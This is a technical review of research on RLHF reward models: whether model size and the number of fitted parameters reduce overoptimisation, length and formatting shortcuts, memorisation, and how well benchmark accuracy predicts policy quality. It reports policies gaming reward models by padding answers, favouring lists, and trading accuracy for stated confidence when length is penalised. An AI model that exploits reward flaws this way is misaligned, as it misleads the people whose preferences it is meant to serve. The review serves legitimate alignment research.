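Better pretraining is the simplest explanation for these results. A language model that has learned more from ordinary text can tell a correct explanation from a confident wrong one, so it only has to learn from the preference data how much that difference matters. There is also a mathematical argument that the number of parameters matters in itself.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model that fits noisy data very closely must have either many parameters or a large Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. If a reward function has a large Lipschitz constant, a policy may be able to raise its reward a lot with a trivial change to a response.

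Suppose there are N data points, each described by D numbers, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If a model with p parameters has an average squared training error below σ² by at least ε, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

(ε/σ) × √(ND/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It generally takes about N parameters to fit N data points, but about ND to fit them smoothly. With 20,000 points and 100 dimensions, 20,000 parameters might be enough for a close fit, but the lower bound on steepness would be ten times what it is with two million.

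The proof starts with one function, chosen without looking at the data. In a space of high dimension D, the values of a function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their average, so the probability that it matches N random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about e^(−ND/L²). A family with p adjustable parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them matches the labels, p must be at least about ND/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

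The theorem has these assumptions:

- The data points are independent draws from a distribution with the clustering property, called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. High-dimensional normal distributions qualify.
- The labels remain partly random even when the input is fully known.
- The model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so it must have memorised some of the noise.
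- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't enormously large.
- Squared error measures the fit.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution over a bounded space, but get a weaker bound of about √(N/p) for neural networks. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses, which are closer to the Bradley–Terry loss than squared error is.

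Bubeck and Sellke compare their theorem with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Those experiments trained networks to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to fool them. Accuracy on the changed images jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The theorem suggests that one to ten million parameters are needed, depending on how many dimensions the images really have. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, but their estimate is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per data point.

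This theorem probably does not explain why larger reward models do better. It shows that a large model can be smooth, but not that training will make it smooth. It also applies only to models that have memorised noise, and Gao and colleagues' labels had no random noise. Even with noisy labels, a reward model may not memorise the noise if it sees each comparison only once, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. That paper found the same relation between data and peak reward at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

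A smooth reward function can also be easy to exploit. The earlier example, which adds half a point per hundred tokens, has no steep sections but still rewards padding. Smoothness protects against trivial changes that earn large rewards, but much overoptimisation comes from large changes to responses in a direction the reward model wrongly favours.

The theorem's bound also doesn't apply to a reward model with 14 weights, which has far too few coefficients to memorise much of the noise in 20,000 comparisons. A designer can avoid the steepness the theorem describes by fitting either too few parameters to memorise noise or many more than memorisation requires. Intermediate models, which can memorise noise but not smoothly, would be the most vulnerable. For a frozen network with a trainable head, p counts only the weights in the head.

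### Better pretraining or more fitted parameters?

The smallest proxy in Gao and colleagues' published trend had about 33 parameters for every training comparison, and the largest had about 33,000. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when there are far fewer fitted parameters than comparisons, as with the 4,096-weight head or the 14-weight scorer.

Each increase in size also changed the pretrained model. The same is true of the comparisons by Hou and colleagues, by Raychev and colleagues, and in Nemotron-Cascade. Other experiments come closer to changing one variable at a time.

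| What changed | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretrained model, same number of fitted weights | Go and colleagues' graders, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, with 14 weights | Win rates rose steadily |
| More fitted parameters, no pretraining | Tien and colleagues' robot rewards | Worse policies with little data, mixed results with plenty |
| More fitted weights, same pretrained grader | Bravansky and colleagues' increase from 14 to 50 features | Win rate fell on one dataset and barely changed on the other |
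| Better pretrained model and more fitted parameters | Gao and colleagues | Higher gold reward and less overoptimisation |

The simplest explanation that fits all four rows is that better pretraining provides most of the benefit and outweighs any harm from fitting more parameters. That would explain why both large reward models and small heads succeed. It is only an inference, because the experiments used different tasks and the one in the third row also changed which features the model could use. Fitting the whole network can also help, because it lets the preference data improve the features. The fully trained DeBERTa reward models, which had more data, beat Go and colleagues' 14-weight model with the Flan-T5-XL grader.

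In one ablation, Raychev and colleagues kept the pretrained model and its size fixed. They saved a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The step-250 version agreed with the gold labels less often than the step-300 version (79.2% against 82.3%) but produced the better policy. Stopping early limits how closely a judge fits its preference data, much as a capacity limit would. This was a single ablation, though, and the result may reflect chance or something specific to reasoning judges.

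Soon after Gao and colleagues published their results, a reader suggested restricting a reward model without shrinking it, by simplifying the proxy beyond the point that gives the best fit to its training data. The suggestion was a comment on a forum post about the paper by its first author, under the username leogao. The reply was that regularisation probably helps a lot but fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. The preference for longer answers is a plausible example, since a single weight can express it.

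A direct test would separate the effect of a larger language model from the effect of fitting more parameters to the preference data. Researchers could freeze language models of increasing size, reduce each one's features to 500 dimensions without using the preference labels, and fit 500 weights to the same comparisons. If β still fell as the language models grew, the extra fitted parameters in ordinary fine-tuning couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then gradually fit more of one model's parameters to the preference data. If β rose, limiting the fitted parameters would make a strong reward model more robust, even though replacing it with a smaller language model would probably make it less robust.

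## Does a small reward model avoid spurious correlations or rely on them more?

A small reward model is less able to memorise chance patterns in its training data, but it tends to rely more on simple rules such as "longer is better". Go and colleagues conflate these two problems when they argue for limiting capacity, because they describe overfitting as picking up spurious correlations.

A reward model needs many parameters to fit thousands of mistaken choices using incidental details of the chosen answers, and those details are useless on new pairs. It needs only one weight to express a preference for length, which holds across the whole dataset.

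### When longer answers win 65% of pairs

In a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 answer pairs, annotators always choose the better answer and ignore length, but the longer answer happens to be the better one in 65% of pairs. A reward model that can measure length but not quality fits this data best by scoring the longer answer log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, higher. It then ranks 65% of pairs correctly. The standard error of its length weight is about 0.015. By the d/N rule, this reward model is nearly ideal because it has one coefficient fitted to 20,000 pairs.

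Now suppose the reward model can also roughly estimate which answer is better, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score difference is the sum of the log-odds from length and from this estimate. If the estimate is right with probability a, the answer it favors gains log(a/(1 − a)) points over the other.

| How often the quality estimate is right | Points for seeming better | Points for being longer | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter |
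|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 0 | 0.62 | 65% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 65% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.62 | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.62 | 95% | 95% |

When the quality estimate is right less than 65% of the time, length decides every comparison on which the two disagree. Length is worth 0.62 points in every row, because it remains useful evidence as long as the estimate makes mistakes, but quality is worth more as the estimate becomes more accurate. If the estimate is right 60% of the time, a policy gains more by padding an answer than by making it look better, whereas at 95% looking better is worth almost five times as much as being longer.

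An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose the problem. Removing length from the reward model in the 60% row would lower its accuracy from 65% to 60%, so a developer who selects for accuracy would keep length. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce the test loss on data like the training data.

A reward model that ranks responses by length gets 7,000 of the 20,000 pairs wrong. A network with enough fitted parameters can memorise those 7,000 and reach 100% training accuracy, yet still rank only 65% of new pairs correctly. A limit on fitted parameters prevents that memorisation. But if the limit also leaves the network unable to compute quality, ranking by length is the most accurate rule it can still learn.

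*One Bias After Another* reports a similar case from tests of real reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, averaging 171 and 184 words. When the correct answers were lengthened to an average of 477 words, it chose them at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to discourage length bias, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

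### Measuring what a reward model has memorised

To find out what reward models memorise, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared how a model handles a pair it has trained on with how it handles the same pair when it hasn't. They define a pair's counterfactual memorisation as

P(model picks the preferred response, pair in training data) − P(model picks it, pair held out).

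If the first probability is 0.95 and the second is 0.30, the score is 0.65, which means the model gets that pair right mainly because it was trained on it. A score near zero can mean that the model does well either way or badly either way, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

The researchers used two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models that users rated from 1 to 100. They also used 137,000 pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, with responses all written by a single language model. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a reward model based on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each pair was in the training data of 20 copies and held out from the other five. They held out all of a user's pairs together, so that a copy couldn't learn a person's tastes from that person's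 other choices.

They then described each pair by features such as length, politeness, emotion and refusals, and trained a small network to predict the probabilities from these features. Three patterns stood out.

A wide gap in human preference was among the strongest predictors of a reward model's success on training pairs, but it mattered much less on held-out pairs. Its average contribution fell from 0.35 on training pairs to 0.11 on held-out pairs in PRISM, and from 0.83 to 0.38 in Community Alignment. The reward models had memorised many comparisons that people found easy. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since a good reward model should handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only the close ones. Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, which added a term based on the gap between the two ratings. Training on Community Alignment used no such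 term and showed the same pattern, although the researchers had to infer the gap from different users' answers to the same prompt.

The reward models also memorised features of how the datasets were built. On PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of the generally popular chatbots, and they memorised the cases in which a popular one lost. On Community Alignment, they did badly on unseen choices by people with no more than secondary education. The models were not given anyone's education level, and the researchers found no difference in these users' English or topics. However, nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment.

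As in the worked example, the reward models applied "longer is better" to new pairs and memorised the exceptions. Measures of length and complexity contributed 0.36 to the predictions for held-out pairs on PRISM, but only 0.15 for pairs in the training data. The most heavily memorised PRISM pairs tended to have brief preferred responses, some of them a single word. Similarly, the reward models generalised readily to answers that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

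These are associations, and the features explained only a third to two-fifths of the variation in counterfactual memorisation. The measurements are also noisy because each held-out probability was estimated from only five copies.

Limiting the number of fitted parameters did not prevent memorisation here. The researchers used low-rank updates, which trained 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the model but still nearly 400 for every pair in PRISM. Training length also mattered. The researchers trained the reward models for three passes through the data, but accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Stopping after one pass would have avoided that loss without making the model smaller.

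The researchers repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. It memorised a little more, did only slightly better on unseen pairs, and relied on almost the same features, so tripling the size had little effect on its use of shortcuts. Reward models with more than ten billion parameters might behave differently.

### Smaller models and the pull of length

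The idea that small models rely more on length comes from work on direct alignment, which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The exact solution for the best policy implies that β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] can be used as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. These methods fit this "implicit reward" to people's choices, so one network is both the policy and the reward model.

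In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried three loss functions and seven strengths of KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately under all three losses and drifted further from its starting point under the same penalty. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with one of the losses.

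They then measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could be explained by summary length, using summaries that each model had written. Length explained far more in the one-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more when the KL penalty was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether because it is small or because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model, extrapolates more strongly from simple features.

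That is a hypothesis, and their measurement is consistent with other explanations. The share of variation due to length can rise because other qualities matter less, even if each extra word adds no more reward than before. Changing the size of the network also changed the policy and the implicit reward at the same time. Length was only part of the problem, since overoptimisation continued, and may have got worse, when the researchers added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

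More recent comparisons of separate reward models also suggest that smaller ones rely more on spurious correlations. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with four and eight billion parameters on the same preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, which sorts comparisons by difficulty. On the easy comparisons, the smaller model scored 91.3% and the larger 90.3%. On the hard ones, where superficial cues such as formatting are poor guides to quality, the smaller model scored 41.3% and the larger 49.8%. The smaller model did worse than guessing on these, so it had learned cues that misled it. The larger model could read responses twice as long during training, which may account for some of its lead.

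*One Bias After Another* includes two reward models that are further apart in size, at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and that their developers trained by the same process. The researchers kept only the questions each model answered correctly on its own, then added a message in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The small model switched to the user's answer 43% of the time and the large one 24%. Another eight-billion-parameter model with different training switched 58% of the time, so size alone did not determine how often a model switched.

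### When extra parameters strengthen a shortcut

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from image classification. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. They passed each picture through a frozen, pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. This resembles training a head on a frozen reward model, because the number of fitted weights changed while the pretrained network stayed the same.

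They judged each classifier by its worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier with 90 weights had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Classifiers large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%, even though their average error was lower. In a second task, the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender. When the researchers trained every layer of a network, its worst-group error rose from 25.6% to more than 60% as they made it wider.

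Their explanation is that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise, because a classifier with no training errors must memorise every example its main rule gets wrong. In their simulation of 3,000 data points, a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time, so relying on it left 300 exceptions. The true signal was much noisier, and from the noise levels they give, a rule based on it would get about 16% of points wrong, leaving roughly 476 exceptions. The large models used the spurious rule, which left fewer examples to memorise. When the spurious feature matched the label only half the time, relying on it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and the large models had lower worst-group error than the small ones.

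In the length example, a network that goes by length has to memorise the 7,000 pairs that length gets wrong. Using a quality estimate that is right 60% of the time would leave 8,000 exceptions, so a network that can memorise its exceptions should go by length. If the estimate were right 90% of the time, it would leave only 2,000. Better pretraining could therefore make a large reward model rely on quality instead of length, while adding fitted parameters after poor pretraining would only help it memorise the exceptions.

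Small classifiers did well in these experiments partly because Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, so that each group counted equally in training. A small classifier that relied on the background would then have a high training loss, because it couldn't memorise the exceptions. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) followed up on ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. For networks that started from random weights, size neither helped nor hurt worst-group performance. For pretrained networks, worst-group performance improved steadily with size on the bird pictures and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When Pham and colleagues varied only the number of weights on top of a fixed network, as in the original bird experiment, worst-group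 error fell at first and then stayed near 50%.

Reward models usually get ordinary training, so Pham and colleagues' results are more relevant to them. A small head on a frozen language model shouldn't be expected to avoid the length shortcut unless the training data or example weights penalize it. Sagawa and colleagues found that, for large networks, discarding data from the common groups worked better than weighting. On the hair-colour task, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Balancing the length example would discard a much smaller share of the data. A developer could drop 6,000 of the 13,000 pairs in which the longer answer won and keep the other 14,000 pairs. But balancing works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

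### Large networks can also settle for the easy feature

A network with enough capacity to compute the right feature still may not learn it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets in which one feature separates the two classes with a single straight cut, while along other features the classes alternate in several bands. It measures a feature's complexity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes.

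In their most telling test, the simple feature predicted 95% of labels and each seven-band feature predicted all of them. Networks of several widths and depths relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features and scored 100%, so neither network size nor a lack of data had kept them from doing so before. With the simple feature present, the networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had evidently memorised most of the exceptions to it, as the reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study memorised short winning answers.

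The tendency persisted in a network 2,000 units wide and appeared in four standard image networks. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks' outputs depended only on the digit. Averaging several networks didn't solve the problem, and neither did training them to withstand small adversarial changes to the input.

The studies by Sagawa and Shah give different reasons why a model might prefer a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues made the true and spurious features about equally easy to compute and varied how noisy they were. In Shah and colleagues' datasets, the complex features were at least as reliable as the simple one but harder to learn. Length has both advantages over quality, since a network can compute it easily and measure it exactly. But length is much less predictive, and a rule that is right 65% of the time leaves far more to gain from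 learning about quality than one that is right 95% of the time.

Shah and colleagues' small networks started from random weights, as did the robot reward networks that relied on irrelevant inputs. The extreme result, a network ignoring everything but the simplest feature, is therefore unlikely to carry over fully to large pretrained reward models.

### How a hundred pairs can create a bias

A reward model can learn a shortcut that is rare in its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example of the formatting they wanted to study from a set of preference pairs, leaving 71,600. They added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had a list or bold text, then trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They tested it on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model should choose the formatted version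 about half the time.

| Share of biased pairs added | Approximate number | Chose the list | Chose bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88% |

About a hundred added pairs were enough to give the reward model a strong preference for lists. This preference was easier to learn because every added pair favoured lists and no other pair provided evidence against them. Real datasets also favour lists overall, but contain some contrary examples. In human comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website, 38.8% of preferred responses contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. Zhang and colleagues also found that policies trained with the biased reward models used more of the favoured formatting.

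Cutting the number of parameters wouldn't help much here, since one weight can express a preference for lists, but regularisation might. Under the earlier formula for effective dimensionality, a direction in parameter space keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of its influence, where α is the penalty and λ grows with the number of pairs that bear on that direction. For closely matched pairs that differ by one unit in a feature, λ is about a quarter of the number of pairs. λ is therefore about 25 for a hundred pairs with lists and 17,900 for a feature that varies in all 71,600 pairs, as length nearly does. A penalty of α = 100 would leave the preference for lists with 20% of its influence and the preference for length with more than 99%.

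A penalty that nearly eliminates reliance on a rare accidental correlation can leave a widespread shortcut in place. It would also weaken rare but important signals, such as the safety comparisons that made up about 1% of the reward model's training data in Mu and colleagues' baseline.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who know about a bias can correct for it, for example by subtracting points for length, but the policy may then exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter policy with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and running each setting four times.

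With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

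Reward models tend to favour answers without phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". In *One Bias After Another*, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Cutting such phrases also makes an answer shorter, so a length penalty and a bias towards confidence both push the policy to cut them. This may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since a heavy penalty could also have cut useful working from the answers.

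Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out this substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction can give exactly the same results on such a test as one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. Even knowing the true reward of every response doesn't solve this, because the difference may appear only in what the newly trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce bias and found that none provided enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved. They propose optimising a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring its accuracy and several biases the correction didn't target.

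Using few inputs doesn't remove the risk, because the inputs are often closely related. If Go and colleagues had dropped the token count from their 14-weight reward model, it would still have included the rating for sufficient detail, which a policy could probably have raised by writing more.

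## How much accuracy does a small reward model give up, and does the trained policy suffer?

On easy comparisons, a reward model with fewer than a billion parameters can be nearly as accurate as one a hundred times larger. It falls much further behind when picking the better response takes knowledge or close reading. The effect on the trained policy is harder to predict, because a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well but predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly.

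### A 400-million-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one

Pan built TinyRM, a family of reward models with 150 and 400 million parameters, on ModernBERT. This network is bidirectional, so it represents each word using the words on both sides, whereas most language models use only the words before it. TinyRM reads the prompt and both responses together, followed by a sentence with a missing word, and predicts the word that names the better response. Pan also tried a conventional scoring head, but it worked less well.

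Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, each for one pass through public preference data. The data had about 182,000 pairs for chat, 55,000 for reasoning and 42,000 for safety. Pan searched for the best learning rate, instruction wording and number of layers to freeze. In the larger network, the best settings froze 26 of 28 layers for chat, 12 for reasoning and 7 for safety. The reasoning specialists also used DoRA, a low-rank update that adjusts the direction and size of the weights separately.

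The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| TinyRM, three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
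| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The larger reasoning specialist matched a model 175 times its size, and the safety specialist came within four points of it. On chat, the small model made twice as many mistakes as the large one. Pan raised the small model's chat accuracy to 83.9% by first training it on ordinary conversations, so part of the gap came from its training data rather than its size.

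The comparison favours TinyRM, as Pan acknowledges, because the other reward models must score each response without seeing the other response. TinyRM also gives no score that can be compared across many responses, so best-of-n sampling would need a series of pairwise comparisons. The headline figures come from three networks, each specialised for one task. A single 400-million-parameter network handling all three tasks did worse than even the 150-million-parameter specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. Pan did not train policies against any of these models.

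### Where the extra parameters help

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare sizes more cleanly in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained conventional Bradley–Terry reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs, starting from Qwen3 language models of four sizes. The table includes two parts of *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). In the factuality part, the reward model must pick the one accurate response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The "ties" part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

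| Test | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RewardBench 2, ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

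Model size makes almost no difference on the easy pairs. On the hard ones, where style favors the worse response, the smallest model does little better than chance. With 26 million pairs, random error in the fit is probably small, so most of the gap is likely to be approximation error, which more comparisons wouldn't fix.

Factors other than size also affect these averages. An eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the same pairs averaged 85.8, 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for an older 70-billion-parameter model, a difference Liu and colleagues credit to better data.

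Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, looked at which kinds of judgement improve with size. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as preferences. As training went on, they tracked the loss on three kinds of test:

- Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or wrong. Loss fell steadily at every size.
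- Objective tests have a verifiably right answer. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest improved on all six.
- Subjective tests record the opinions of people or of GPT-4. No model kept improving with more data. The smallest was clearly the worst, but the other two were about equal.

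The subjective result may partly reflect the tests, because many raters reward length and formatting, and the larger models relied less on these. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on human judgements, but not on GPT-4's.

They also fine-tuned models of those two sizes in the ordinary way on 800,000 preference pairs. The larger model was only two points better at predicting human preferences (68.1% against 66.2%), but 11 points better at recognising correct answers to college-level knowledge questions (79.0% against 68.0%). It was slightly worse on one of the harmlessness tests.

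Figures from 2026 broadly fit this picture, but the effect of size depends on the kind of reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models that output a score improve little between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while models that write out a verdict improve a lot between 7 and 32 billion. Small models are especially poor at judging without training for it. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports a 41% drop on RewardBench 2 for judges with eight billion parameters or fewer. It proposes an easier task, in which the model guesses the prompt from the response and rewards the response if the guess resembles the real prompt.

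A reward model's accuracy in predicting individual taste may not depend much on its size. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested Skywork models with one, three and eight billion parameters on personal preferences in three domains. The largest model was the most accurate in two domains and the least accurate in the third.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss than one with six billion. But the larger model's training was less stable, and using it for reinforcement learning required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies, so OpenAI used it for policies of every size.

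Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward models produced worse policies than moderately accurate ones. They saved reward models at many points in training and used them to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions. The lowest reward-model accuracies were near chance, and the highest were between 69% and 77%. They suspect the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

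This is weak evidence because the researchers judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 70% to 78% were hardly better than those of the best models under test. All the reward models also had the same architecture and size, so the experiment is about how long to train a reward model, not how many parameters to give it.

Later work supports a more modest claim, that accuracy is an unreliable guide when reward models differ in kind. *CodeScaler* (2026) compared five reward models on programming problems:

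| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Result with best-of-8 | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 72.2 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 81.5 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

Within the CodeScaler family, larger models were better on every measure. But training with the smallest one produced a much better policy than training with the Skywork model, which had higher benchmark accuracy and nearly five times as many parameters. With best-of-8 sampling, the Skywork model did better.

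A larger reward model can fail where a smaller, similarly accurate one succeeds. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with the smaller reward model, but with the larger one its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed.

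The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues show a similar mismatch between judge accuracy and policy quality. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only judges, but the answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy mattered more early in policy training than late. Training a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the policy that used the trained judge reached a higher peak than the policy that used the untrained one. After the decline described earlier, however, the policy with the trained judge finished with a gold rating of 501, compared with 542 for the other policy.

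Larger reward models still tend to produce better policies when little else changes. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a policy for answering questions about images improved with each increase in the grader's size. Its score on a visual search test rose from 80.1 with a 7-billion-parameter grader to 90.1 with a 72-billion-parameter one. But the benefit can depend on the task. Hou and colleagues compared two reward models, and the larger one gave better results on mathematics, science and programming but worse results on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese. They suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in people's preferences.

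### Why a reward model with perfect rankings can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two responses it scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce for a prompt. The variance of these scores is called the reward variance.

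Suppose a policy is equally likely to give four responses, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True reward | Close scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The close scores rank all six pairs correctly, while the spread-out scores reverse B and C, which lowers their accuracy to 83%. Both lists average 0.5, but the variance is 0.00025 for the close scores and 0.075 for the spread-out scores.

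In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number that sets its probability. Training raises that number at a rate equal to

probability × (score − average score).

For response A, this is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with the close scores and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 with the spread-out ones. Summed over all four responses, these effects make the true reward rise about 15 times as fast at first with the less accurate reward model. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a fixed gain, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

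With a KL penalty, closely spaced scores not only slow learning but also limit how much the policy can improve. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives response A only 30% of the time under the close scores, compared with 95% under the spread-out scores. A developer could fix this by lowering β or stretching the scores, and some algorithms automatically rescale the scores for each prompt. But stretching also magnifies errors. If each score had a random error of about 0.05, the close scores would often rank the responses in the wrong order, and rescaling couldn't correct the ranking.

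Best-of-n sampling has no such problem. It returns response A under either list, because only the ranking matters.

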